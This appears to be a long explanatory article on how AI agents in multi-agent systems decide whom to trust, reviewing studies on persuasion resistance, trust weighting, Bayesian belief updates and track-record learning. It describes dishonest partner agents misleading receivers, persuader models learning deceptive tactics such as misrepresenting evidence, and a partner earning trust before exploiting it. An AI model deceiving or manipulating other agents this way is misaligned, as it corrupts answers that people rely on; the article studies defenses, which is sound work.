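With perfect labels, the receiver gets 64 points from honest partners (0.8 × 80) and 15 from its own answers when the partner is dishonest (0.2 × 75). If the labels are right only 70 per cent of the time for both kinds of partner, the receiver rejects three in ten honest partners and believes three in ten dishonest ones, and it does worse than if it had ignored everyone. In this example, labels help only if they are right at least 79 per cent of the time.

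The receiver loses 5 percentage points on average when it turns away an honest partner, the difference between 80 and 75, and loses 75 when it believes a dishonest one. Honest partners are four times as common, but the receiver still loses almost four times as much by believing an extra 1 per cent of the dishonest ones as by turning away an extra 1 per cent of the honest ones.

A receiver that is right only 40 per cent of the time on its own does better by always adopting the other agent's answer than by using the labels. Always adopting still makes it right 64 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent when it uses labels that are 70 per cent accurate.

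The last row of the table assumes that the receiver and its honest partners make unrelated mistakes. To reach 91 per cent, the receiver would have to recognise the right answer whenever either agent had it, in which case it would not need labels.

### Training against both errors

Researchers introduced persuasion-balanced training in 2024 so that models would abandon correct answers less often but still correct wrong ones. Two models start with different answers to a trivia question and discuss it. The method continues the conversation along several branches, so that a model changes its answer in some and keeps it in others. It scores each reply by whether the branches that follow lead to the correct answer, and trains a model to prefer the higher-scoring replies.

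In the melting-point example, a model should learn to keep its answer if it said tin and another agent says lead, but to switch if it said lead and the other agent says tin. Both cases involve the same kind of disagreement, so training on only one teaches the model a general habit of resisting or accepting. Models trained only to resist also rejected correct answers, and models trained only to accept also adopted wrong ones.

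Balanced training also helped teams of a stronger and a weaker model. Without it, the team's accuracy depended on which model answered first and could fall to the weaker model's level. After training, the order mattered less, and the stronger model more consistently raised the weaker one's accuracy. Conversations between models with 7 or 8 billion parameters were enough to train a model with 70 billion.

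In later work with a related method, training Llama-3.1-8B on both good and bad persuasion also made it better at resisting misinformation and accepting corrections. Neither prompting nor training only for resistance improved both.

Balanced training teaches the receiver to judge whether an answer looks right, but gives it no information about who is speaking. The receiver can therefore improve most on questions where it can recognise a correct answer that it failed to produce. If a partner's answer is a metal whose melting point the receiver doesn't know, the receiver still needs to know how reliable that partner is.

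### How much resistance a prompt or training adds

A test that uses only misleading messages rewards stubbornness. In the opening example, if all partners were dishonest, a receiver that never yields would score 75 per cent and one that always yields would score zero. With only honest partners, always yielding would score 5 points higher than never yielding.

Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?*, ran a test of the first kind on six models, using 1,236 yes/no questions about general knowledge, medicine and whether a text is hateful. GPT-4o wrote arguments for the wrong answer, and the models received them over up to four turns. After each turn, the researchers asked for a one-word answer in a separate check that did not enter the conversation. The check matters because a model can reject an argument in its reply and still change its answer.

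The robustness score is 100 minus the percentage of all questions on which the model changed a correct answer to a wrong one. With basic arguments and no extra tactics, the score averaged 72 for GPT-4o-mini and 3.5 for Llama 3.2-3B. Medicine was the weakest domain, with an average of 18 across the models.

The score is a flawed way to compare models with different knowledge. A model that starts with 60 per cent of answers correct can make harmful switches on at most 60 per cent of the questions, so its score can't fall below 40, while the score of a model that starts with 95 per cent correct can fall to 5. Corrective switches also don't raise the score.

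Larger models were not always harder to mislead. Qwen 2.5-7B averaged 49 and the 72-billion-parameter version only 33, although the larger model did slightly better on general knowledge. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), which studies models as legal decision tools, cites earlier work that found larger models and reasoning models harder to persuade. The Qwen result is one comparison within one model family, so it doesn't overturn that finding, but it shows that a developer cannot infer resistance from size.

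Huang and colleagues also tested whether a model is harder to mislead if it has to state its confidence from 0 to 5 with each answer. Stating confidence can strengthen people's beliefs, but it lowered the models' average robustness in 12 of the 18 combinations of model and domain. Qwen 2.5-72B became easier to mislead under every tactic in every domain, while Llama 3.2-3B and Mistral 7B often became harder to mislead.

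The effect also depended on the tactic. Stating its confidence made GPT-4o-mini only 1 point less robust to the basic arguments on general knowledge, but 49 points less robust when the system prompt also described how prone the model was to confirmation bias. This may be because the confidence number has little connection to what keeps the answer stable.

Before a model changed its answer, its stated confidence usually fell over several turns. A developer could treat this fall as a warning that another agent is gaining influence over the model. A sound correction should lower confidence too, so the warning would be a reason to check the agent's claim but not enough to reject it.

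The researchers then tried two defences. One was a sentence in the system prompt telling the model to "maintain correct answers even when presented with persuasive arguments". The other was fine-tuning (further training) each model on 400 examples that taught it to name the persuasive tactic and keep the correct answer. They drew each model's test questions from those that had misled it under at least one condition.

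| Model | Robustness with no defence | With the prompt | With fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 60.1 | 95.0 | 98.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 35.7 | 72.1 | 79.3 |
| Qwen 2.5-72B | 33.1 | 59.5 | 63.1 |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 39.2 | 41.8 | 41.4 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 13.1 | 39.2 | 13.7 |
| Llama 3.2-3B | 9.1 | 24.5 | 11.5 |

*These scores are for answers without a stated confidence.*

In the three models that fine-tuning helped most, the prompt produced most of the gain that fine-tuning did. In the two Llama models, the prompt did much better than fine-tuning. GPT-4o-mini was fine-tuned through OpenAI's service, while the other models were fine-tuned by adjusting only a small set of added parameters, so differences between models in the table may partly reflect the fine-tuning method.

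A score of 98.6 could come from good judgement or from never changing an answer. An instruction to keep correct answers doesn't identify which ones are correct, so the simplest way for a model to follow it is to keep them all. The fine-tuning examples also favoured keeping answers, because the model's initial answer was right in every one. Huang and colleagues checked that fine-tuning preserved most of the models' initial accuracy. Testing whether the models also remained open to correction would require starting with questions they get wrong and giving them good arguments for the right answers.

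### Persuaders that learn what works

Huang's arguments came from a fixed set of tactics, but a persuader can also learn from its own successes. Against such a persuader, a model's resistance to familiar tactics is weaker evidence of safety. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) finds that persuaders rewarded only for success learn effective shortcuts that are dishonest or otherwise unwanted.

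In that study, the persuader plays a prosecutor, and an auditing model checks its arguments for named techniques. One is misrepresentation, which includes changing what a witness saw or presenting a tentative finding as definite. A receiver that has the evidence can compare each claim with it, but one that sees only the prosecutor's summary has to decide how far to trust the prosecutor, and how well the summary is written is little help in deciding.

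Persuasion also depends on which two models are involved. *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026) measures it between models released more recently than those in Huang's test. Gemini 3.1 had a large effect on Gemma 4-31B in two experiments, but the effect was in the opposite direction in a third. Grok 4.20 had no measured effect on Gemma 4-31B in the first experiment.

In the third experiment, several partners had no measured effect on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 Mini. Many of these estimates are exactly zero with no spread, which could mean that the receivers firmly resisted persuasion or that the task could not reveal its effects. Either way, a receiver's response to one partner should not be used to predict its response to another.

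### One openness setting for every partner

Developers sometimes tell an agent to be open-minded. Bilgin, Sami and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Belief Boxes and Open-mindedness on Persuasion*, tested what this does. They gave each agent a "belief box", a list of statements in its prompt with a strength from 1 to 5 for each, and an openness level from very low to very high. They describe a change of belief as

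new strength = old strength + openness × force of the argument

where openness lies between 0 and 1. If an argument has a force of −4 against a belief held at strength 5, an agent with openness of 0.25 ends at 4, and one with openness of 1 ends at 1. No program computed this in the debates. The prompt asked the model to estimate its new belief strength from the discussion so far.

The first experiment used 46 cases in professional ethics, each with arguments from the winning and losing sides of an earlier debate. Each agent started on one side and was given the other side's argument. When instructed to be more open, Llama 3.3, Phi-4 and GPT-4o-mini changed their beliefs more often, whether the argument they were given was the better or the worse one.

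The same level of openness also affected models differently. When agents at the highest level debated a single opponent who defended a wrong answer to an exam question, Llama 3.3 and Phi-4 gave up the correct answer in about 18 per cent of cases, and GPT-4o-mini in 3 per cent. In the ethics cases, Phi-4 abandoned the winning side 35 per cent of the time and GPT-4o-mini never did.

Larger groups of opponents sometimes had less influence. On the exam questions, all three models gave up the correct answer slightly less often with three opponents than with one. In the ethics cases, Phi-4 gave in to four opponents more often than to one, while Llama 3.3 gave in less often.

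A personality questionnaire was not a reliable scale either. Llama 3.3's score for open-mindedness rose from 30 at the lowest level to 77 at the middle one, then fell to 71 at the highest. Llama 3.3 scored above Phi-4 at the two highest levels, but Phi-4 changed its beliefs more often in the ethics cases. As with reported trust, a developer has to look at the agent's behaviour.

A single openness setting for all partners can't solve the problem in the opening example. If the receiver adopts any partner's answer with probability λ, its accuracy is 75 − 11λ per cent, so the best setting is zero, which gives 75 per cent. If every partner were honest, accuracy would be 75 + 5λ per cent and the best setting would be one. With the example's mix of partners, the receiver can reach 79 per cent by adopting answers only from honest partners, but this requires a separate setting for each partner, or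 at least for each group of partners it can tell apart.

Other descriptions of the receiver can also change how open it is to its partner's influence, even when they don't mention the partner. When Huang and colleagues used a system prompt that described GPT-4o-mini as having low self-esteem, its robustness fell by 19 points on average. A developer who wants an agent to sound modest should therefore test whether the wording also makes the agent easier to mislead.

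### Calculating the new belief outside the model

If a prompt changes a model's openness to other views unpredictably, a developer can have a separate program update the belief instead. The language model still reads and writes the messages, while the program stores the belief and calculates how much it changes.

*Belief Engine*, by Yang, Flechtner and colleagues, describes a system of this kind for simulated debates. The model extracts arguments into a structured memory, and a rule on the log-odds scale then updates the agent's stance. The developer sets two controls in advance. Evidence uptake determines how strongly new arguments count, and prior anchoring determines how strongly the agent holds to its starting view. They resemble the tilt and prior weight in Kawada and Kellis's rule, except that those are estimated from the model's answers.

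Changing these controls reliably changed how stances developed with several language models. The researchers also tested the system on debates between people whose opinions were recorded before and after. It worked best for participants whose final opinion followed the arguments it had extracted. Others kept their opinion or moved against those arguments, which the rule could explain only by anchoring or by something outside the extracted evidence. This test measures how well the rule describes people, so it does not show that a model using the rule would answer more accurately.

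Akbar, Platnick and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents*, give a full rule for a question with two sides. The program keeps a count α (alpha) for one side and β (beta) for the other, and the agent's belief in the first side is α/(α+β). A second model, the appraiser, reads each message and returns a number e between 0 and 1 for how strongly it supports the first side. The program then updates the counts:

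new α = α₀ + γ(α − α₀) + we
new β = β₀ + γ(β − β₀) + w(1 − e)

Here α₀ and β₀ are the starting counts, and their sum κ (kappa) is the strength of the prior. A large κ makes an agent stubborn. The factor γ (gamma) reduces the influence of earlier messages, and w is the weight of each new message. The researchers set γ to 0.7 and w to 1 for every agent and varied only κ.

For example, three agents each start 80 per cent sure of B, and each receives a message that strongly favours A, so e is 0.1 for B.

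| Prior strength κ | Belief in B after one message | After two such messages | After endless repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 36% | 26% |
| 4 | 66% | 59% | 48% |
| 16 | 76% | 73% | 68% |

Because old messages fade, a partner can't push the belief past a fixed limit by repeating itself, and the most stubborn agent never drops B. The same limit applies to any number of honest, independent partners who all report A, so the protection against repetition also blocks some justified corrections. If messages don't fade (γ = 1), repetition eventually brings all three agents to 10 per cent.

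The rule is Bayesian, but unlike the Bayesian formula for a partner's reliability, it treats each message as a fraction of a vote and estimates the balance of votes, so each message pulls the belief towards e. If the agent with κ at 4 is 80 per cent sure of B and hears moderate support for B, with e at 0.7, its belief falls to 78 per cent. Hearing B from a partner with 70 per cent reliability should instead raise that belief to 90 per cent. Averaging can make sense in a simulation of public opinion, which the researchers built the layer for, but using it unchanged to combine independent reports about a melting point would be a mistake.

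The layer also gives every partner the same weight, w = 1, but a developer could set w separately for each one. Only the ratio of κ to w determines how far a message moves an agent, so cutting one partner's w to a quarter weakens that partner's influence as much as making the agent four times as stubborn would. The agent stays as open as before to everyone else. If the developer suspects a partner of deliberate deception, they can set that partner's w to zero.

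Akbar and colleagues tested the layer with GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 mini, Llama 4 Scout and Claude Sonnet 4.6, using 20 agents and an invented policy question. They set seven levels of stubbornness and estimated each level from how far agents moved towards the speaker's belief. The estimates were in the right order for all four models but somewhat too low, with agents set to 32 estimated at 25 to 30. A developer can therefore set stubbornness and expect it to show in behaviour, though the test did not cover questions on which the models already have strong views.

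### Weighting peers by their confidence

The belief layer doesn't specify how a separate weight for each partner would be set. *UMAS* (Li, Duan and colleagues, 2026) bases each weight on that partner's own confidence. It scores how uncertain a group's answer is, using the probabilities that models assign to the words they write. It doesn't change what the agents say to each other.

Each response has a confidence c, the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the whole text. This is a negative number, and values closer to zero mean more confidence. When an agent revises its answer after reading a peer, UMAS compares their previous confidence scores:

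difference = (peer's confidence − receiver's confidence) / receiver's confidence

It converts this difference to a number between 0 and 1 with the function 1/(1 + e^(−x)), where e is the base of natural logarithms. It averages the results over all peers and subtracts the average from 1. The result is the trust weight t, which UMAS uses to update a running confidence score:

new running confidence = (1 − t) × old running confidence + t × confidence in the revised response

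The comparison between peers also uses these running scores. Suppose the receiver's score is −20 and a peer's is −10. The relative difference is −0.5, which gives a trust weight of 0.62. If the receiver's revised response has a confidence of −8, its running score rises to about −12.5. If the peer is unsure, with a score of −40, the trust weight is only 0.27 and the receiver's score rises to about −16.8. An equally confident revision therefore raises the receiver's score less when it follows advice from an unsure peer.

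The formula also limits how much a peer can matter. Both scores are negative, so the difference can never fall below −1, and the trust weight can never exceed 0.73. A revision therefore keeps at least 27 per cent of the receiver's old score, even when the peer is completely confident.

UMAS then averages all agents' running scores over all rounds. The researchers tested how well this average separates right from wrong final answers in two kinds of multi-agent system, on five sets of questions in general knowledge, mathematics, medicine and programming. They used AUROC, the chance that a wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a right one. An AUROC of 50 per cent is no better than guessing.

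| Method | Llama 4 Scout | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Best existing method | 63.0% | 64.9% |
| Average over all agents and rounds, without trust weights | 70.3% | 71.5% |
| UMAS with trust weights | 74.9% | 74.0% |

Most of the improvement comes from looking at the whole discussion instead of the final answer. Trust weights add another 4.6 and 2.5 points. They helped most when peers differed widely in confidence, which makes sense because equally confident peers get the same weight.

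The score can also be used to choose between several runs of the same discussion. With five runs per question and GPT-4o mini, picking the least uncertain run raised accuracy by 5.5 to 12.6 points over a single run. The trust weights account for only a small part of this gain. On one set of mathematics problems, selection reached 96.3 per cent with trust weights and 94.8 per cent without them. On one general-knowledge test, selection did slightly better without them.

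Confidence is a reasonable cue only when confident peers tend to be right. A dishonest peer that always answers wrongly may do so with complete confidence, and UMAS would then treat it as credible. Li, Duan and colleagues did not test peers that misreport their confidence. They acknowledge that the method can't detect an error that every agent makes confidently, which is a serious limit for models that share many of their mistakes.

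### What a log of updates can catch

When a model changes its answer, the transcript may not show why. The model may have found an argument convincing, drifted from its assigned role or echoed the last speaker. Yang and colleagues designed their system partly to separate these causes by recording which evidence changed the model's stance. Li, Wang and colleagues call auditable belief updates a missing safety layer for systems with several agents.

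A useful log would record who made each claim, how the appraiser scored it, how much weight the partner had, and the belief before and after. A developer could then rerun the update with one partner's weight set to zero and see whether the final answer changes. If a trusted partner later turns out to be dishonest, the developer can find the beliefs it influenced and recalculate them. Removing one partner's influence is harder when a model updates inside the conversation, because later messages may already build on that influence.

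The main objection is that a language model still has to turn each message into evidence. If it misses an argument, accepts a false quotation or scores a bad argument highly, the program will apply its rule correctly to the wrong input. An attacker can also target this language model instead of the agent.

Akbar and colleagues found that even small, consistent misreadings can have large effects. The appraisers' scores correlated with the speakers' actual beliefs at 0.94 to 0.97. Such a high correlation means that stronger beliefs received higher scores, but the scores could still all be slightly too low. When the researchers made the agents very easy to persuade, groups whose beliefs initially averaged 50 per cent ended at 15 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4.6, 1 per cent with Llama 4 Scout and 50 per cent with GPT-5.4.

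The researchers had adjusted each appraiser using 100 statements that one person had scored by hand. This corrected the appraisers' overconfidence but not their bias toward one side. The bias was easy to find because the program recorded both the speaker's belief and the appraiser's score for every message. A real partner's belief is usually unknown, so a developer would have to test the appraiser separately on messages whose strength people have already judged.

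The model's actions also have to follow the recorded belief. They largely did in this simulation, where GPT-5.4 mini's stated opinions, on a scale from 0 to 100, had a correlation of 0.99 with the stored values. However, Kawada and Kellis's models often adopted suggestions they had rejected in a separate test, so a developer shouldn't assume that a correct value in the log leads to a correct answer. On a factual question, a program could make the answer match the recorded belief by selecting the option with the highest stored probability.

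An external rule can still guarantee a limit on how much one message changes the agent's belief, however persuasive the message is. In the belief layer, a message adds at most w to either side's count. Suppose an agent with a κ of 4 starts 80 per cent sure of B, and its first message gets the most favourable reading for A. The agent will be 64 per cent sure of B if w is 1 for that partner, and 75 per cent sure if w is a quarter. This limits how far a manipulator can exploit the appraiser's mistakes, but it also limits the effect of an honest partner's decisive proof. The developer can make an exception for claims that a calculator or another independent tool has checked.

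## Trust learned from a partner's track record

A program that weights each partner separately needs to estimate how reliable each one is. It can base the estimate on a partner's past answers, but a new partner has no past answers, so the program has to start from a default estimate.

### What a stranger's word is worth

Philosophers of testimony disagree about this default. In *Content Preservation* (1993), Tyler Burge argues that people are entitled to accept what others tell them, without prior evidence about the speaker, unless they have a stronger reason not to, such as signs of lying or incompetence. He reasons that an intelligible message is a sign of a rational source, and that a rational source is, other things equal, a source of truth.

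Elizabeth Fricker rejects this general entitlement in *Against Gullibility* (1994). She argues that speakers are often insincere or mistaken, so a hearer who accepts their word without assessing them is gullible. The hearer should watch for signs of insincerity or incompetence and have grounds for trusting this speaker on this subject. Ordinary knowledge of people and the topic often supplies those grounds, so the hearer often doesn't need to investigate.

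An objection to Fricker is that much of this ordinary knowledge itself came from other people's testimony. She allows that children learn by simple trust, but expects more of adults. Burge's argument is harder to apply to language models, which can write intelligible text whether or not it is true. He could reply that a receiver who knows this has a reason to doubt the text. The two views differ most when the receiver knows nothing about its partner. Burge would then allow it to accept the partner's claims, while Fricker would not.

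### Counting right and wrong answers

To put a default into numbers, the receiver can credit a new partner with some imaginary past answers, a of them right and b wrong. After n real answers, s of them right, its estimate becomes

estimated reliability = (a + s) / (a + b + n)

This is the Bayesian estimate of a partner's fixed but unknown reliability if a beta distribution describes the receiver's initial uncertainty. Suppose a trusting receiver starts with a count of 8 right answers and 2 wrong ones, and a cautious receiver starts with 1 of each.

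| Real answers seen | Trusting receiver's estimate | Cautious receiver's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 50% |
| 3 right out of 4 | 79% | 67% |
| 0 right out of 4 | 57% | 17% |
| 37 right out of 50 | 75% | 73% |

If both receivers are 80 per cent sure of B on a two-option question and a stranger says A, the trusting one falls to 50 per cent and the cautious one stays at 80. After fifty answers from the same partner, their defaults have little effect. The choice of default therefore matters most in systems where partners change often.

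The number of imaginary answers also affects how quickly the estimate changes. The cautious receiver starts with only two, so four mistakes are enough to lower its estimate of a partner to much worse than chance. If it started with 10 right and 10 wrong, its estimate for a stranger would still be 50 per cent, but four mistakes would lower it only to 42 per cent.

### Verified outcomes and agreement

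The receiver can count a partner's right answers only if it finds out which ones were right. *The Temporal Dynamics of Belief-based Updating of Epistemic Trust* (von Sydow, Merdes and Hahn, 2019) distinguishes two ways of learning trust. Outcome-based learning compares a source's claims with what turns out to be true, for example by checking pregnancy test results against later births. Belief-based learning compares the claims with what the receiver already believes. In Bovens and Hartmann's belief-based model, a surprising claim lowers trust in its source.

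Outcome-based learning treats the final outcome as certain. Von Sydow and colleagues point out that this invites a regress, because trust in the observed outcome also needs justifying. In practice, an observation such as a measured melting point is usually much more reliable than the partner it is used to judge. A more common problem is that nobody checks the partner's claim.

The receiver can then judge its partners by how often they agree with it, provided that it is usually right and they make different mistakes from its own. A receiver that is right on 80 per cent of two-option questions will agree 74 per cent of the time with an independent partner that is right on 90 per cent, and half the time with one that guesses. A receiver that is right only half the time will agree equally often with both, so it can't use agreement to tell which is more accurate.

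Shared mistakes can make a less accurate partner look more reliable. Suppose the first receiver is wrong on 20 of 100 questions and a partner is wrong on 30, with the same wrong answer as the receiver on 15. The two agree on 80 questions, the 65 they both get right and the 15 they get wrong together. If the receiver judges partners by agreement, it will rank this one above the independent partner that is right on 90.

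### How Olsson's model can entrench a mistake

Erik Olsson's model of belief-based learning updates belief and trust after every message. Belief changes by the usual formula for a two-option question, with the average of the reliabilities the receiver considers possible in place of r. If P(h) is the receiver's probability for the claim h before the message, trust changes by the rule

new weight on reliability x ∝ [x × P(h) + (1−x) × (1−P(h))] × old weight on x

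The weight on each possible reliability rises or falls depending on how well it explains the message, given what the receiver already believed.

Suppose a receiver is 95 per cent sure of B, but the correct answer is A. It initially estimates its partner's reliability at 67 per cent on average, as if it had already seen the partner give 2 right answers and 1 wrong one. The partner then repeatedly answers A, each time based on new evidence.

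| Times the partner has said A | Belief in B | Trust in the partner |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.0% | 67% |
| 1 | 90.5% | 52% |
| 2 | 89.6% | 43% |
| 3 | 91.9% | 37% |
| 4 | 95.1% | 31% |

After the second message, the receiver's trust in its partner is below 50 per cent, so it treats the partner as usually wrong and counts each further "A" as evidence for B. After four correct reports, it is slightly more confident in its wrong answer than it was at the start.

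The receiver goes wrong because it stores belief and trust separately and loses the connection between them. The partner has been right every time if A is true and wrong every time if B is true. A receiver that kept a separate record for each possibility would be 79 per cent sure of B after four messages, and further reports of A would make it less sure. Von Sydow and colleagues similarly call agents naive Bayesians if they apply Olsson's model one message at a time.

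In simulations that Hahn, von Sydow and Merdes published in 2018, isolated agents started with 66 per cent trust in their source and received ten pieces of evidence. Agents that updated their trust had about the same errors as agents that kept it fixed, and did slightly worse when the source was clearly better than chance. Neither type coped with a source that was usually wrong. Updating helped somewhat when the agents started with accurate information about how often such claims are true.

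In the 2019 study, von Sydow and colleagues placed 50 agents in a network where they could share opinions. When the evidence was right 66 per cent of the time, agents that updated their trust approached the truth faster at first, but agents with fixed trust later overtook them. In some runs the updating agents split into lasting camps, even though they had no loyalties or motives to divide them, because each camp could treat the other's messages as evidence for its own view. An isolated agent that never changes its trust learns slowly, but eventually reaches the truth if its evidence is better than chance.

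### Models shown a history of agreement

Language models also respond to past agreement. *LLMs Can't Handle Peer Pressure* introduces KAIROS, a simulated quiz with 3,000 multiple-choice questions on reasoning, knowledge, common sense and creativity. The researchers first ask a model each question without peers. They then show it an invented history of earlier rounds with its peers, along with the peers' answers to the current question, and ask again.

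A peer's trust level is the share of earlier rounds in which it gave the same answer as the model: 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 per cent. In the final round, the peer either supports or opposes the model's answer, and an opposing peer is either "hard" or "easy". If the model was right, a hard opponent picks the wrong option most plausible to the model, and an easy one picks the least plausible wrong option. If the model was wrong, a hard opponent picks another plausible wrong option, and an easy one gives the correct answer.

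KAIROS measures utility, which is the rate of corrective switches, and resistance, which is 100 per cent minus the rate of harmful switches. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-14B.

| What the peers do | Measure | Trust level 0% | Trust level 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support a correct answer | Resistance | 95.4% | 99.2% |
| Name the most plausible wrong option | Resistance | 67.5% | 54.0% |
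| Name the least plausible wrong option | Resistance | 73.6% | 51.2% |
| Repeat the model's mistake | Utility | 9.2% | 2.9% |
| Give the correct answer | Utility | 67.1% | 72.5% |

A history of full agreement with its peers made the model much easier to mislead and only slightly easier to correct. What the peers said in the final round usually mattered more than their record. The model accepted about two thirds of corrections even from peers that had never agreed with it.

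The trust level in KAIROS measures how often a peer agreed with the model, whether or not the model was right. If the model had answered 60 per cent of the earlier questions correctly, a peer at the 100 per cent level would also have been right 60 per cent of the time. A peer at the 0 per cent level would have been wrong on those questions but could have been right on some of the rest. KAIROS therefore can't show whether models trust reliable peers more than unreliable ones. The researchers also chose each peer's final behaviour at random, independently of its trust level. The model had no way to detect that the history therefore gave no information about whether the peer was right this time.

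The researchers tried to improve five Qwen and Llama models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. With peers present, the models' average accuracy was 52.4 per cent when a prompt encouraged them to judge independently, 48.2 per cent when they were asked to reflect on their answer and revise it, and 44.2 per cent after supervised fine-tuning on correct answers. Reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct final answers without constraining the models' reasoning, did best at 60.7 per cent.

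Fine-tuning lowered resistance by 16 percentage points and raised utility by 7. It greatly improved performance when peers gave the correct answer but could reduce it when they gave a plausible wrong one, which is what we would expect if the models had mainly learned to copy. Reinforcement learning kept the gain in utility and brought resistance back to within a point of its original level. Much of its benefit came from making the models better at answering the questions on their own, since they scored 65.6 per cent without peers. Their score still fell by almost 5 points when peers joined in, and the study's accounts of whether training made this relative loss larger are mixed.

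### Judging the record before seeing the new answers

In *Epistemic Context Learning*, Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026) tested whether models use a track record that does reflect correctness. They showed two small models how two peers had answered five earlier questions, one always correctly and the other always incorrectly. They trained the models with reinforcement learning to answer a new mathematics or programming question with the peers' answers in view, then changed the peers' behaviour in two ways.

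In the "Flip" test, the reliable peer gave a wrong answer and the unreliable peer gave the correct one. A model that relied on their records should have done much worse than before the swap. But when the models could read the peers' reasoning, their accuracy was 84 to 87 per cent before the swap and 81 to 89 per cent after it, so they were mostly judging the new answers and ignoring the history. This can be a good strategy when the reasoning is easy to check. When both peers were wrong, however, accuracy fell to between 20 and 49 per cent. One model that had solved 65 per cent of the mathematics problems on its own solved only 49 per cent with two wrong peers.

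Zhou and colleagues then split the task into two stages. In the first stage, the model sees only the history and summarizes how reliable each peer is. In one version, the summary ends by naming the most trustworthy peer. In the second stage, the model sees this summary, the new question and the peers' new answers, but not the original history. During training, it receives one reward for naming the reliable peer and another for answering correctly.

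The separation matters because a model that sees everything at once can decide which new answer looks best and then name the peer that gave it. When peers gave only answers, the one-stage version's accuracy on mathematics fell from 73 to 62 per cent after the researchers added the reward for naming the right peer. Under the same conditions, the two-stage version with both rewards reached 81 per cent.

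In a harder test, one of four peers was always right and the other three gave wrong answers with persuasive reasoning. The table shows each model's accuracy on 90 general-knowledge questions. Qwen 3-4B had special training, while the other models followed the two-stage procedure without that training.

| Model | No history | Two stages | Two stages, after the reliable peer turns wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
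| Qwen 3-4B | 78.9% | 90.0% | 65.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 80.0% | 91.1% | 66.7% |
| GPT-5-mini | 84.4% | 90.0% | 83.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 87.8% | 98.9% | 65.6% |

The last column shows that the models now rely on the record, as intended. It also shows how much they lose when a trusted peer fails. A partner could exploit this by earning trust and then abusing it. GPT-5-mini lost the least, probably because it checks the trusted peer's answer more thoroughly.

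If every peer is wrong, a model that relies on them has no correct peer to follow. On 40 difficult science questions where peers gave only answers, Gemini 3 Flash scored 87.5 per cent without the history and 97.5 per cent with the two-stage method. When all the peers were wrong, it scored 72.5 per cent without the history and 35 per cent with the method. At those rates, the method improves overall accuracy as long as all the peers are wrong on fewer than about 21 per cent of questions. When the model could also see its own independent solution, it scored 100 per cent normally and 55 per cent when every peer was wrong, which raises that limit to about 42 per cent. These limits are rough because there were so few questions.

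The history contained the peers' past answers but not the correct ones, so a model could identify the reliable peer only if it knew enough to grade those answers itself. This is a form of belief-based learning, though it happens outside training. On general knowledge questions, the models tested picked out the reliable peer in at least 82 per cent of cases. On science questions, the larger models did so in 85 to 93 per cent of cases, but Qwen 3-8B did so in only about 40 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing.

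The gains were also smaller when the peers were four ordinary models trying to answer correctly. Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3 Pro benefited little. Zhou and colleagues suspect this is because the strongest peer was Gemini 3 Flash itself, which had little new information to offer them.

### Deciding whether to consult at all

A model can know exactly which partner is best without knowing whether that partner is good enough to trust. *BaRe-Mem* (Feng, Huang and Poria, 2026) addresses this with a memory that learns from verified outcomes. It estimates the reliability of each partner and of the receiving model itself, separately for each question.

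After someone verifies an answer, the program records +1 if it was right and −1 if it was wrong. It also records a numerical description of the question and the answer, taken from the receiver's internal activity. A Bayesian linear regression then predicts the score of a new answer by adding a term for how well its source does on similar questions, a term for the content of the answer, and a constant. If μ (mu) is the predicted score and v its uncertainty, the estimated reliability is

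Φ(μ / √(1+v))

where Φ (phi) is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. Greater uncertainty pulls the estimate towards 50 per cent, where every partner starts.

In a simplified version with one partner, no information about the questions and a standard starting uncertainty of 1, two right answers raise the estimate from 50 to 72 per cent, and a wrong one then lowers it to 59. The estimate never rises above 84 per cent in this version, even for a partner that is always right, so it is safer to use the figures to rank partners than to treat them as literal probabilities.

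The program uses the estimates in two ways. It reduces the attention that the receiver pays to the text of less reliable partners, and it decides whether the receiver should read their answers at all. For that decision, let T be the estimated reliability of the best partner and κ (kappa) the receiver's estimated accuracy alone. Let ρ (rho) be its accuracy when it has trustworthy advice and δ (delta) the accuracy it loses when the advice is bad. Then

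expected accuracy with advice = Tρ + (1−T)(κ−δ)

When good advice helps and bad advice harms, this is at least κ if

T ≥ δ / (ρ + δ − κ)

This is Kawada and Kellis's reliability frontier in different notation, but BaRe-Mem predicts κ from the receiver's answer and the receiver's record on similar questions instead of sampling many answers to each question. It learns ρ and δ from previous consultations.

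Feng and colleagues tested the method with six partners and replaced a growing share of their answers with fluent but misleading ones. On the harder of two groups of tasks, Qwen3-14B scored 66.5 per cent alone. The table shows its scores with advice.

| Share of answers replaced | Accuracy with advice, no memory | Accuracy with BaRe-Mem | Questions on which it consulted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 69.8% | 76.1% | 90% |
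| 25% | 65.6% | 72.8% | 83% |
| 50% | 60.4% | 71.6% | 76% |
| 75% | 55.2% | 69.9% | 61% |
| 100% | 50.6% | 68.6% | 21% |

With BaRe-Mem, the receiver remained more accurate than it was unaided throughout. A version that reweighted partners but always consulted them fell below the receiver's unaided accuracy once misleading answers dominated, because it could only choose the least bad partner. On the easier tasks, misleading answers did little harm, and the receiver still consulted partners on about 85 per cent of questions.

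Verified answers can be expensive, but the method needs few of them. Recording outcomes for less than 1 per cent of the questions, fewer than about 170, produced a clear improvement. In a separate test, a lead agent completed more tasks when it used the memory to assign subtasks to other agents than when it chose agents by their number of past successes. This suggests that it is worth learning which questions a partner is good at as well as how often it is right.

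The method has two practical limits. The developer needs access to the receiver's internal activity, which companies usually don't provide for models offered only as an online service. The regression also gives old and new outcomes equal weight, and Feng and colleagues prove that the order of outcomes doesn't affect the estimate. If a partner with a long record of correct answers suddenly becomes unreliable, the estimate for that partner will fall slowly. A developer could give old outcomes less weight, but would then have less evidence about partners that haven't changed.

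### Estimating reliability without known answers

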